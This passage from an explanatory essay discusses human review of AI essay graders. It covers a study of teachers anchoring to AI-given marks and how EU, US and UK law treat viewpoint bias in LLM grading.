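In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct.

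When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 chose marks that were 1.4 points from the correct one on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

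Every teacher saw an earlier mark, so the experiment can't show how much seeing one affects reviewers' marking. But the teachers made sizeable errors even with a list of the correct answers, which essays don't have. If reviewers treat essays the same way, they will leave more of an AI's penalty in place for the side it marks down. A reviewer who shares the model's bias may not see an error at all.

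Williamson warns that having a person review every AI mark saves no effort and risks anchoring the reviewer to the AI's mark. It is safer to have a person and the AI mark each essay separately, and to send large disagreements to another marker. Williamson advises checking whether these disagreements affect some groups of students more than others. A school could also check whether they affect essays arguing some positions more than others, but it would need to record whether the AI's mark was higher or lower than the person's, even when the difference was too small to trigger a review.

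Appeals help students who notice a mistake. A student who loses half a point has little reason to appeal, and can't know that an essay arguing the opposite view would have scored higher. Even a successful appeal corrects only one student's score, unless it leads the school to test the grader again. The person who re-marks the essay should not see the first score or the grader's comments.

### The EU AI Act

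Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that evaluate learning outcomes are high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses in education, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system is high-risk if it proposes grades for work that counts towards a final result. A system that only gives feedback during a course is not high-risk unless teachers also use its reports to decide grades. Systems that evaluate applications to determine admission are high-risk too, so a European university that scored admissions essays as Virginia Tech does would probably be covered. Having a teacher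 approve the marks doesn't change the classification because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose.

General chatbots are a harder case, because their makers may not have intended them for grading. Under the Act, an organisation that changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose to a high-risk one can take on the maker's duties. That might apply to a school that uses a chatbot to assign final grades.

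The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes an existing requirement that makers of high-risk systems have ways to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The requirement doesn't name viewpoint bias, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on "political or any other opinion", so there is a good argument that the requirement covers a grader that penalises one side. The law does not prescribe a particular test.

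The Omnibus also allows more organisations to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. Previously, only the makers of high-risk systems had this permission. EU law treats data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs as sensitive, so the change could help a university that wants to sort real essays by the position they take. Researchers who write their own mirrored pairs don't need students' data.

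### Graded speech in American public schools

In the United States, the First Amendment protects students' speech at public schools and universities, but courts give teachers wide freedom over grades. In a central case, Settle v. Dickson County School Board (1995), a ninth-grader in Tennessee wanted to write a research paper on the life of Jesus. Her teacher had not approved the topic and gave her a zero when she refused to choose another. A federal appeals court ruled for the school, holding that judges should not interfere with grading that serves learning, unless the grade is a pretext for punishing a student's religion, political views, race, gender or economic class.

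Settle's case was about the choice of topic. Courts disagree about how far schools can favour a viewpoint in schoolwork. In Peck v. Baldwinsville (2005), a kindergarten pupil had put a picture of Jesus in a poster about the environment. The appeals court that covers New York held that viewpoint discrimination could be unconstitutional even when a school had an educational reason. The appeals court that covers Oklahoma gave schools more freedom in a 2002 case about tiles on a school wall. But in Axson-Flynn v. Johnson (2004), it let a drama student's claim continue because the university's stated reasons might have been a pretext for religious discrimination. A student in a dispute like the one at the University of Oklahoma could make the same argument.

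This test is hard to apply to an LLM grader, because pretext depends on motive. If a model takes off half a point for a position and nobody at the school knows, the student will probably struggle to prove pretext. The case would be stronger against a school that had found the scoring gap and kept using the grader, which unfortunately gives schools a reason not to check for one. Separate offsets could also cause legal trouble, since a public school would be adding points for a viewpoint, even if only to cancel a penalty.

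### Academic judgement in the UK

The main safeguard for school exams in England is a ban on using AI as the sole marker. Ofqual (2024) set out the ban in its policy on AI, which it reissued in July 2026, and Williamson confirmed the ban in January 2026. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that the rules define an assessor as a person. AI can still help to check human marking.

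Universities set their own rules on marking, and students have limited ways to challenge the result. In England and Wales, they can take complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA can't consider any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. The OIA defines this as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. A student can't ask the OIA to decide that an essay deserved 68 instead of 58, but can complain that the marking process was unfair.

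Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) asks whether this protection covers marks that AI produces. This isn't settled. If a lecturer marked the essay before seeing the model's score, the judgement is clearly the lecturer's, but if a model alone decided the mark, it is hard to see whose expert judgement the law would protect. It is also difficult to say whose judgement it is when a lecturer approves a mark that the model proposed, especially if the lecturer barely read the essay.

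Wonkhe argues that who or what decided a mark is a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate. In a case the OIA published in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than an AI detector's result. A marker's account may be less convincing when AI marking is part of the university's official process.

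Even if the OIA agreed to examine an AI mark, the student would need evidence of viewpoint bias. The best evidence would be the grader's results on mirrored pairs, but a student is unlikely to have these unless the university or its supplier has run the test and shared them.

### No explicit duty to test for viewpoint bias

None of the rules described here explicitly requires anyone to test a grader for viewpoint bias. The EU's duty on bias comes closest, but it will not apply to graders until December 2027.

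British equality law might require a narrower check. Public bodies must consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, which include religion and some philosophical beliefs. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the Bridges case that South Wales Police had breached this duty, partly because it had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A student could argue that a public university must likewise check whether its grader penalises religious arguments. An opinion about votes at 16 probably wouldn't count as a protected belief, so the university could meet this duty without testing for most kinds of viewpoint bias.
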